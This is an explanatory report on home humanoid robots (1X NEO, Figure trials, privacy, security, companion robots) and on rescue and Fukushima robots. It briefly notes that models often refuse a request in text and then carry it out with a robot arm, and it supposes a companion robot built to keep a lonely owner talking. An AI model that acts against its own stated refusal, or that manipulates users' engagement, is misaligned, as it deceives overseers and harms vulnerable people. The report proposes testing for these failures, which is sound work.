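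| UBTech U1 Lite and U1 Pro | 119,800 and 169,800 yuan (about $17,600 and $25,000) | More than 13,000 advance orders, with deliveries due from September 2026 | Sold for companionship, not chores |

NEO buyers pay a refundable $200 deposit. 1X plans to deliver purchased robots before rented ones and to enter other countries from 2027, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). 1X doesn't appear to have published how many customers have received a robot. In late October, the Russian magazine Computerra reported that NEO was on sale but still controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset.

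In the Wall Street Journal's test, 1X's NEO robot took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher, according to Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025). DroneXL (2025) reports that it also took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and five minutes to load a few dishes. A person teleoperated the robot for every task. John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, called the product a scam. That seems too harsh, because 1X was open about the operator.

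The test is also more than a year old. In January 2026, 1X (2026) announced a model that, according to the company, lets NEO attempt tasks with objects the robot has never encountered. A month later, Rivière and Denain wrote that NEO's demonstration of watering plants did not appear to be autonomous. 1X doesn't appear to have published what share of the work its operators do now.

A subscription can't pay for much teleoperation. If a NEO costs 1X $20,000 and lasts five years, the robot uses up $333 of the $499 monthly fee. The remaining $166 would pay an operator on $30 an hour for about five and a half hours a month, or 11 minutes a day, which is enough time for five shirts at the speed of the press test. The cost, lifetime and wage are guesses. NEO therefore needs to become much more autonomous, or much faster, before 1X has many subscribers.

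Figure has published better evidence from a test in 30 rented homes around San Francisco, where its humanoid had to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, Figure had trained the robot on these tasks elsewhere but collected no data in the 30 homes. Tidying counted as a success only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Without earlier training on recordings of people, it succeeded only 9% of the time.

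The strict criterion hides some of the robot's skill. If it succeeded at tidying 56% of the time, with 14 toys and an equal, independent chance of putting away each one, that chance was

0.56^(1/14) ≈ 96%

The 56% doesn't show how many of the failures were safety interventions, which would bother many families even if one toy left under the sofa wouldn't. The robot is also slow. In Figure's own video, it took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

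Rivière and Denain assessed six household tasks in February and considered only laundry folding and bedroom tidying close to real use. Their best example of sustained work came from Dyna Robotics, whose robots folded more than 200,000 towels in three months, 99% of them well enough to accept. But the robots were folding similar towels for commercial customers, whereas a family's laundry is mixed.

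A Chinese plan to place 100 humanoids in households could produce a record of months of work in occupied homes, something neither Figure nor 1X has published. The record will be much more useful if the organisers publish every failure and the hours that teleoperators worked.

### Who can see into the home

A home robot needs cameras to find its way and microphones to take spoken instructions. When a NEO owner schedules a session for a difficult chore, an employee at 1X's headquarters in California sees and hears what the robot's sensors pick up, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. Robots in Life's *1X NEO*, an unsigned directory page, states that owners approve each session and can put rooms off limits, and that software can blur people and mask conversations.

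| Question | Answer for NEO | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| What records? | Cameras and microphones | How much the robot records outside sessions |
| Who can watch? | 1X's operators, once the owner approves | Whether guests and children have any say |
| What does 1X keep? | Data from real tasks, for training | For how long |
| Can the owner decline? | Yes, for training | How useful the robot is without an operator |

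Owners of 1X's NEO robot can let an operator do the dishes and still refuse to let 1X train on the recording, so two news reports that seem to conflict can both be true. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that early buyers have to agree to let employees see into the home and control the robot. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes 1X telling customers that owners can always opt out of helping to improve NEO.

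Opting out later is less effective. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer, told TechRadar that training on someone's data is "virtually impossible to completely unwind". 1X can delete a video of a kitchen, but training on it has already changed the model's parameters, and nobody can pick out the video's effect on each one.

1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day before orders opened, covers the company's website and doesn't mention the robot's cameras, microphones or operators. It lets 1X pass personal information to the police in response to lawful requests, and to a new owner if someone buys the company. 1X may have separate terms for NEO's recordings, but people should be able to read them before paying a deposit.

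Privacy protections can also conflict with safety. Blurring the woman in the bath would protect her privacy, but it could also prevent an operator from noticing that she was slipping under the water. Showing the operator only an outline of her body might be a decent compromise.

### Why companies want the recordings

Robots work better in new homes when they are trained on recordings from many other homes. Physical Intelligence trained versions of its model π0.5 with and without data from robot arms placed in many other homes. In tests unlike the training data, the full model followed instructions 94% of the time, while the version without those recordings did so 33% of the time.

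Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," according to DroneXL. Each owner who opts out leaves 1X with less data for improving its robot. A company that needs this data could make sharing the default, hide the setting or charge more for privacy. If a robot cost $499 a month with sharing and $699 without, poorer families would be more likely to accept being recorded. A company that refused to use any of these methods might fall behind a rival that used them.

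A company can get recordings without putting robots in customers' homes. Figure plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores, according to *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026). 腾讯科技 reports that the project produces about 35 minutes of recordings every second, so about 2,100 people are filming at any moment. At that rate, Figure collects as much human video in eight days as NVIDIA used for GR00T 2, and a billion dollars a year comes to about $54 per hour of recording.

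This is fairer than training on recordings of customers by default, because the people filming have chosen to do it and are paid, though their housemates and children may not have agreed. Consent is also less clear in Figure's partnership with the property company Brookfield, because a landlord's agreement isn't the same as a tenant's. The partnership gives Figure access to video from 100,000 homes, according to Sacra's *Figure's Home-Data Strategy*.

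The Robot Report relays a more relaxed view that home robots may become mainstream despite early privacy worries, as Airbnb and Uber did. People may well accept the robots, but Airbnb's success is poor evidence that they will accept being watched indoors, because Airbnb banned indoor security cameras in 2024.

### Security flaws

Hackers have already taken control of simpler home robots. In 2024, they took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities and shouted racial insults through the speakers. Ecovacs blamed passwords that owners had reused on other websites. Researchers had warned of separate flaws in its robots that summer. The company first said users need not "worry excessively", then promised fixes.

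In September 2025, two researchers disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up of several Unitree humanoids and robot dogs. The flaw could let someone nearby take control of a robot, and an infected robot could infect others. The researchers said Unitree had stopped answering them. After they published, Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would send out updates.

Recordings can also leak without a hacker. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that images from test versions of the Roomba vacuum, including one of a woman on a toilet, had ended up on social media. Contract workers who labelled the images for training had shared them. iRobot said the people in the test homes had agreed to the recording, and it ended its contract with the labelling company.

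The same failures would be worse in a humanoid than in a vacuum, because a hijacker could use it to open the front door as well as to spy on a family and insult them. A switch that physically cuts power to the cameras and motors would help, because it works even when someone else controls the software.

### Help, company and dependence

Disabled people may have the most to gain from home robots. *Independence in the Home* (Padmanabha et al., 2024) describes a week in which a man with quadriplegia who can't speak used head movements to control a wheeled robot in his own home, both for household tasks and to care for himself. The study had only one participant, but it shows that teleoperation can increase privacy, because operating the robot let him do some things for himself that a carer would otherwise have had to do.

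NEO isn't ready to help disabled and older people. 1X hopes it eventually will, but admits that the company is still refining these uses, according to eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*.

There is more evidence about companion robots. Salvador describes a 2025 review of 41 studies of care robots, which reported benefits for depression and quality of life along with concerns about usability and safety. But the measured benefits can be smaller when a study has a good comparison group. In a trial with 415 people with dementia in Australian care homes, Moyle and colleagues (2017) gave one group Paro, a robotic baby seal, and another group the same seal with its robotic features switched off. The working robot held residents' attention better, but the switched-off seal did about as well on most other measures.

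Whether robots reduce human contact depends largely on what employers do with the time saved. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found that Japanese nursing homes with robots employed more care workers, fewer of whom quit, and used physical restraints less. James Wright, an anthropologist who studied a Japanese care home, saw staff spend time moving, cleaning and setting up robots that were supposed to save them work. In a private home, relatives may visit less often once they know a robot is there.

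People also get attached to robots that companies can switch off. In December 2024, the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 companion robot for children, would stop working without the company's servers. Parents had to explain this to their children. Embodied later released software to help owners keep their robots running. Regulators could reasonably require every company that sells companion robots to do the same.

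UBTech's U1 raises the same problem for adults. Its advance orders are more than ten times the company's sales of full-size humanoids in 2025, according to China Daily. UBTech says U1 robots recognise over 20 emotions with more than 90% accuracy, and that they are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". A robot that recognises loneliness could suggest phoning a friend, but a company that earned money from longer conversations would have reason to make it keep its owner talking instead.

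The China Humanoid Robotics Committee of 100 and the China Machinery Industry Federation responded to such robots in July 2026 by calling for ethical limits. China's internet regulator had already proposed firmer rules in December 2025 for AI that imitates human companionship. The draft would have made providers remind people to take a break after two hours, step in when users became dependent, and stop offering older people imitations of their relatives. The last rule might deprive some grieving people of comfort, but it would also make people with dementia harder to deceive.

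### Leaving a robot alone with a vulnerable person

No published evidence comes close to justifying this for a task like bathing. Figure's 420 trials involved toys, towels and beds, and the care studies mostly involved robots that can't help a person bathe.

A developer could collect the evidence, though. Suppose a family would accept at most one serious injury caused by the robot in 10,000 days. By the rule of three, robots would need about 30,000 days without such an injury, which 100 robots could complete in 300 days. A trained person would have to be present throughout, and any injury that person prevented would have to be counted as if it had happened. With eight-hour days at $30 an hour, the supervision would cost $7.2 million, less than 1% of what Figure plans to spend on filming chores.

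Those days would have to take place in many different homes, with people as frail as the eventual users and the same version of the software throughout. Testers should also stage events too rare or dangerous to wait for, such as a power cut while the bath is filling, a dummy sliding under the water or a stranger at the door asking the robot to unlock it. The robot would have to act correctly, not just give the right answer in text, because models often refuse a request in text and then carry it out with a robot arm.

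Home robots should be approved for one task at a time. A robot that fetches a blanket needs much less evidence than one that handles pills or hot water. Without a robot, many older people would have no help. About one in four Americans over 65 falls each year, and some lie on the floor for hours. A robot that only detected falls and phoned for help could be worth having long before anyone trusted it to help a person bathe.

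Researchers could test whether such a robot does more good than harm by offering it to a randomly chosen half of a group of older people who live alone. They should then compare the two halves on injuries, hospital stays, loneliness and how often family and carers visit.

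## Robots in disaster zones

Rescuers at a collapsed building have only a few days to find survivors, while a developer can test a home robot for months before anyone relies on it. Robots have already worked at damaged nuclear reactors, fires and earthquake sites. People controlled nearly all of them remotely, and few came from the companies now competing to build general-purpose robots.

### What makes a disaster site different

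Two earthquakes, of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5, struck northern Venezuela 39 seconds apart on 24 June 2026. *Saving lives during Venezuela’s twin earthquake catastrophe* (Goering, 2026) reports that many of the buildings there were of a type whose floors tend to fall flat on top of each other. Such a collapse leaves only narrow gaps where someone might survive. Hundreds of aftershocks followed, and each could shift the slabs again, so a robot's map from the morning might be wrong by the afternoon. Dust covers a robot's camera lenses and gets into its joints, and concrete and steel block radio signals.

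In damaged reactors, robots also face radiation and water. Inside Unit 3 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, which melted down in 2011, the dose rate reaches about 7.5 gray an hour. A person who stayed for half an hour would absorb almost 4 gray, a dose that kills roughly half of those who go untreated.

Training data are also much harder to get. The bracket bench will look the same tomorrow, so a developer can record another thousand demonstrations there. A collapsed building changes by the hour as rescuers dig, and no other building will collapse in quite the same way. Fukushima is an exception because the wreckage will be there for decades, so engineers have time to rehearse on full-size copies.

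Different rescue jobs need different machines. A search robot has to fit into gaps and detect people. An inspection robot has to take accurate measurements, sometimes for months. Clearing debris takes the strength of a crane or an excavator. Handling casualties takes strength, a gentle touch and medical judgment, and people still do almost all of it by hand.

In a collapsed building, a humanoid is too big to fit through most gaps and too weak to lift most slabs. Agility's Digit 5, for example, can repeatedly lift only about a third of an adult's weight. A humanoid would be more useful in a building that is still standing but too dangerous for people to enter, such as a leaking chemical plant where someone has to climb the stairs and close a valve.

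### What robots have done in real emergencies

| Date | Site | Robot | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | Fukushima | PackBot, a tracked military robot | Teleoperated | Took readings inside the reactor buildings |
| October 2011 | Fukushima | Quince, a tracked rescue robot | Teleoperated | Got stranded when its cable failed |
| September 2017 | Mexico City earthquake | Snake robot | Teleoperated | Found no survivors |
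| April 2019 | Notre-Dame fire, Paris | Colossus, a firefighting robot | Teleoperated | Sprayed water where the roof might fall on firefighters |
| March 2026 | Fukushima Unit 3 | Tiny drones | Teleoperated | Filmed the bottom of the reactor vessel |
| June–July 2026 | Venezuela earthquakes | Snake robot | Teleoperated | Found no survivors |
| June–July 2026 | Venezuela earthquakes | XTEND drones | Partly automatic, under an operator | May have helped save one man |
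| Since October 2026 | Fukushima Unit 2 | 22-metre arm | Pre-tested programs, under operators | Inspection under way |

The drones at Unit 3 weighed 95 grams each and entered through an opening about 14 centimetres wide. They gave the first view in 15 years of the bottom of a melted reactor's vessel, showing a large hole and lumps that were probably melted fuel (Newsday, 2026).

They also measured radiation without a dosimeter on board. Radiation makes white specks in a camera's picture, and TEPCO's *Unit 3 PCV Internal Investigation (non-submerged area) using Micro-drones* (2026) explains how the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, used this. It had measured about 0.6 gray an hour near the entrance, so the dose rate elsewhere was roughly

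0.6 × (specks there ÷ specks near the entrance)

The cameras on the Fukushima Daiichi drones could withstand a total dose of 200 gray, or about 27 hours at the highest dose rate, but the battery lasted only 13 minutes. The radio signal limited the drones more, and TEPCO has to improve it before they can explore the lower floors. It will then also try areas they couldn't fly in last time. TEPCO had earlier cancelled drone flights at Unit 1 because a crawling robot that was supposed to relay the video stalled on the way, according to Value the Markets' *First drone probe of melted fuel inside Fukushima Daiichi reactor halted*.

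The arm at Unit 2 is 22 metres long, weighs 4.6 tonnes and must pass through an opening with one or two centimetres to spare. Its operators start movement programs that engineers have already tested on a full-size copy of the opening, and they watch the arm through cameras and a virtual model, according to TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026). This method of control is closer to a welding arm's program than to a robot foundation model. Despite the testing, a joint stuck in July, and the arm's original cameras withstood less radiation than their maker had specified.

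Fuel removal at Fukushima is extremely slow. It was supposed to begin in late 2021, according to Insurance Journal's *Robot to Remove Melted Nuclear Fuel From Japan’s Damaged Fukushima Reactor* (2024). TEPCO has so far retrieved about 0.9 grams with a simpler device, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). That is about a billionth of the estimated 880 tonnes of debris in the three reactors.

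Remote control has been more useful for ordinary heavy work. In June 2026, TEPCO began using a remotely controlled crane to remove the 615 fuel assemblies from Unit 2's fuel pool. Radiation beside the pool reaches 5 millisieverts an hour, according to Jiji Press' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026), so a worker there could reach Japan's yearly limit of 50 millisieverts in ten hours.

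In Venezuela, a team from Carnegie Mellon University searched several sites with a snake robot, which one of the researchers drove. The university's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela* reports that the robot found no survivors but helped crews rule out some places. In Mexico City in 2017, an earlier snake robot looked into two gaps that ordinary search cameras couldn't reach, according to *Snake Robot Urban Search After the 2017 Mexico City Earthquake* (2018).

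Ruling out a gap is useful, but how useful depends on the sensors. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone is in a gap, and the robot would detect that person 80% of the time. If it detects nobody, the chance that someone is there falls to

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

If the robot would detect a trapped person only half the time, finding no one lowers the chance that someone is there only to 18%, and a crew might be wrong to leave. After Mexico City, the university's researchers wanted to add microphones and gas sensors, which could help detect someone hidden behind a slab.

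The only reported rescue with a robot's help in these cases involved drones from XTEND, a defence company. Local reports credited the drones with helping a Mexican team free a man 72 hours after the earthquakes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli drone tech helping Mexican rescuers in Venezuela*. The drones navigated while an operator directed the mission. It is unclear from the account whether they found the man or only helped the team reach him, so it is weak evidence that he would have died without them.

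### What has improved since the DARPA Robotics Challenge

The Fukushima disaster led DARPA, the American military's research agency, to hold a contest for robots that could work in damaged buildings. In the final in California in June 2015, robots had to drive a car, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, cross rubble, climb stairs and complete a surprise task. DARPA repeatedly cut the fast data link for up to 30 seconds to imitate a bad connection. Team KAIST from South Korea won $2 million by completing all eight tasks in 44 minutes and 28 seconds, according to the robot-trade blog Robozaps. Its humanoid could kneel and roll on wheels, which helped it avoid the falls that ended many other robots' attempts.

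Since then, robots have improved most at walking, largely thanks to training in simulation, and have also become better at exploring without a radio link. At DARPA's 2021 Subterranean Challenge, the winning team's walking robots and drones located 23 of 40 objects hidden in an underground course in an hour, with one human supervisor and long periods without contact. The team used ANYmal, a four-legged robot that its developers at ETH Zürich are still adapting to harder ground for future rescues (Rosero, 2026, *Robots al rescate*).

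Robots also tolerate harsher conditions. At a Chinese rescue-robot final in October 2026, a robot dog worked in a container at around 140°C, and other robots carried loads through mud or searched in thick smoke, according to People's Daily Online's *Robotics competition drives emergency response innovation in S China's Guangzhou* (2026). But the organisers chose those hazards in advance, and a real fire may present all of them at once, along with a falling ceiling.

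Robot hands have improved much less reliably. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's humanoid picked up objects from a laboratory floor in 46% of attempts, and picking them up from rubble is much harder.

### Would a general-purpose model help?

Google DeepMind advertises that Gemini Robotics understands everyday commands and that people can redirect it without technical language. The company calls this "ideal for instructing robots through volatile, hazardous environments" but cites no disaster field test to support the claim.

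There is a decent argument that general-purpose models would make robots more useful in disaster zones. Volunteers and foreign teams can't spend a week learning a robot's controls. In Venezuela, the Carnegie Mellon team depended on a Spanish-speaking member to talk to local rescuers, and a robot that understood Spanish could have taken some instructions from them directly. A general model might also handle a kind of door that no engineer had planned for.

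However, talking to a robot is difficult in a disaster zone because excavators are loud, masks muffle speech, and crews with listening devices need silence. More importantly, a rescuer can't redirect a robot after losing contact with it. The robot could also lose its planner just when it has to decide for itself, because Google's reasoning model runs on the company's servers. Google also bans safety-critical uses of that model, which seems to exclude most rescues.

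Researchers could test the claim fairly cheaply. They could ask rescue teams to search the same mock collapse with robots controlled by joystick and by speech, amid noise, dust and radio failures. They could then compare how many dummies the teams found and how much rubble they disturbed with each method.

Fukushima may provide a test at a real site. Japan's government and TEPCO plan to set up a group of companies and universities in 2026 to work on AI-controlled robots for the plant, according to *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* (김, 2026). Candidates include drones, data-collecting robots and arms that cut pipes. These robots could practise on copies of the site for years, so success at Fukushima would be only weak evidence that they could help after an earthquake.

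### Losing contact beside a trapped person

Suppose a robot is beside a woman with a slab across her leg when its radio link fails. It could wait, retreat or try to lift the slab.

If the robot has already sent a survivor's location, it should usually stay still, keep a light on and play a recorded message saying that help is coming. If it found her after losing its signal, it should go back to the last place where it had one, because otherwise nobody will know where she is. Either way, it has to leave while it still has enough battery to get out, since a robot that runs out of power could block the only route to her.

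Lifting the slab is much harder to justify. The robot should try only if

risk that lifting kills her < chance that it frees her × survival lost by waiting

After the 1995 Kobe earthquake, at least three-quarters of the people whom rescuers pulled out on the first day were alive, compared with about a quarter on the second day. This fall of about two percentage points an hour gives a rough idea of the harm caused by delay, but probably overstates it because rescuers reached the easiest cases first.

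If contact usually returns within ten minutes, waiting lowers her chance of survival by about 0.3 percentage points. If the robot has a 50% chance of freeing her, the acceptable risk of it killing her is then at most 0.17%. If contact would take six hours to restore, waiting lowers her chance of survival by 12 points, and the acceptable risk rises to 6%. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 50 realistic trials without a fatal mistake to support the 6% limit, and about 1,800 for the 0.17% limit.

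Lifting a load off a trapped person could kill them, even if the lift goes perfectly. Freeing a leg after hours of pressure can release enough potassium into the blood to stop the heart, so medics often give fluids first. Rescuers can also help people while they wait to be freed. In Venezuela, they got water to a security guard they couldn't yet free, according to CBS News' *Rescue teams in Venezuela race to save security guard trapped under building* (2026). Until someone has done the trials, today's robots should therefore never move a load off a person while out of contact with their operators, however long the blackout lasts.

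The rescue service should set this rule before the robot enters, with advice from doctors and structural engineers. The developer should supply the failure rates and make sure the robot follows the rule, but it shouldn't decide how much risk a trapped person faces. At each site, the commander could choose among a few tested settings, such as "wait 20 minutes, then return". An international body such as INSARAG, the United Nations' network for search and rescue, could write the defaults so that teams from different countries don't use robots with conflicting rules.

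TEPCO already plans for its robot arm to fail inside the reactor. If operators have to leave the arm there, they are to leave it straight so that they can recover it easily. If the tip fails, they can cut it off. TEPCO has also confirmed that they can withdraw the arm even if all its cameras stop working. These rules were easier to write because there is nobody to rescue inside the reactor.

### Who pays for rescue robots

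Rescue services are a tiny market for robots. Commercial UAV News counted 44 teams from 27 nations in Venezuela. If each team bought two robots at $100,000 each, they would spend $8.8 million in total.

Each robot would also spend most of its life in storage. Over five years, a $100,000 robot costs $80 per day of use if a factory uses it 250 days a year, but $2,000 per day of use if a rescue team uses it ten days a year.

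Most of the machines therefore come from other fields. The American military funded PackBot's development, and XTEND moved from gaming to defence. The Unit 2 arm is based on technology for maintaining fusion reactors, according to IRID's *The Project for Development of Technology for Detailed Investigation* (2026), but it still took from 2017 to 2026 to develop and deliver. The snake robot in Mexico City was a laboratory machine more than ten years old.

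Competition over factory humanoids should make motors, batteries and cameras cheaper, but factories have little reason to pay for a robot that can crawl through wet rubble or detect breathing behind a wall. Armed forces probably help rescuers more than factories do, because soldiers also need robots that tolerate dust and work without GPS.

A better robot may not be the best use of a rescue budget. Saltman, Soares and Araujo (2026) report in *Venezuelans scour collapsed buildings by hand while government machinery stands unused* that almost a week after the earthquakes, Venezuelans were digging by hand while a government excavator stood idle for lack of gasoline.

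Governments can create competition where customers don't, as DARPA did with prizes. Japan's industry ministry plans a budget of about 400 billion yen ($2.5 billion) related to the Fukushima robots. For earthquakes, a much cheaper measure would be to pay a few laboratories and companies to keep robots packed and crews on call. *‘Snakebots’ assist Venezuelan earthquake victims* (Stepler, 2026) reports that Carnegie Mellon's team got involved only because a Venezuelan woman in Atlanta asked the chatbot Grok who could help. The team was in Miami with its robots within 24 hours of her request but didn't start work in Venezuela until six days after the earthquakes.
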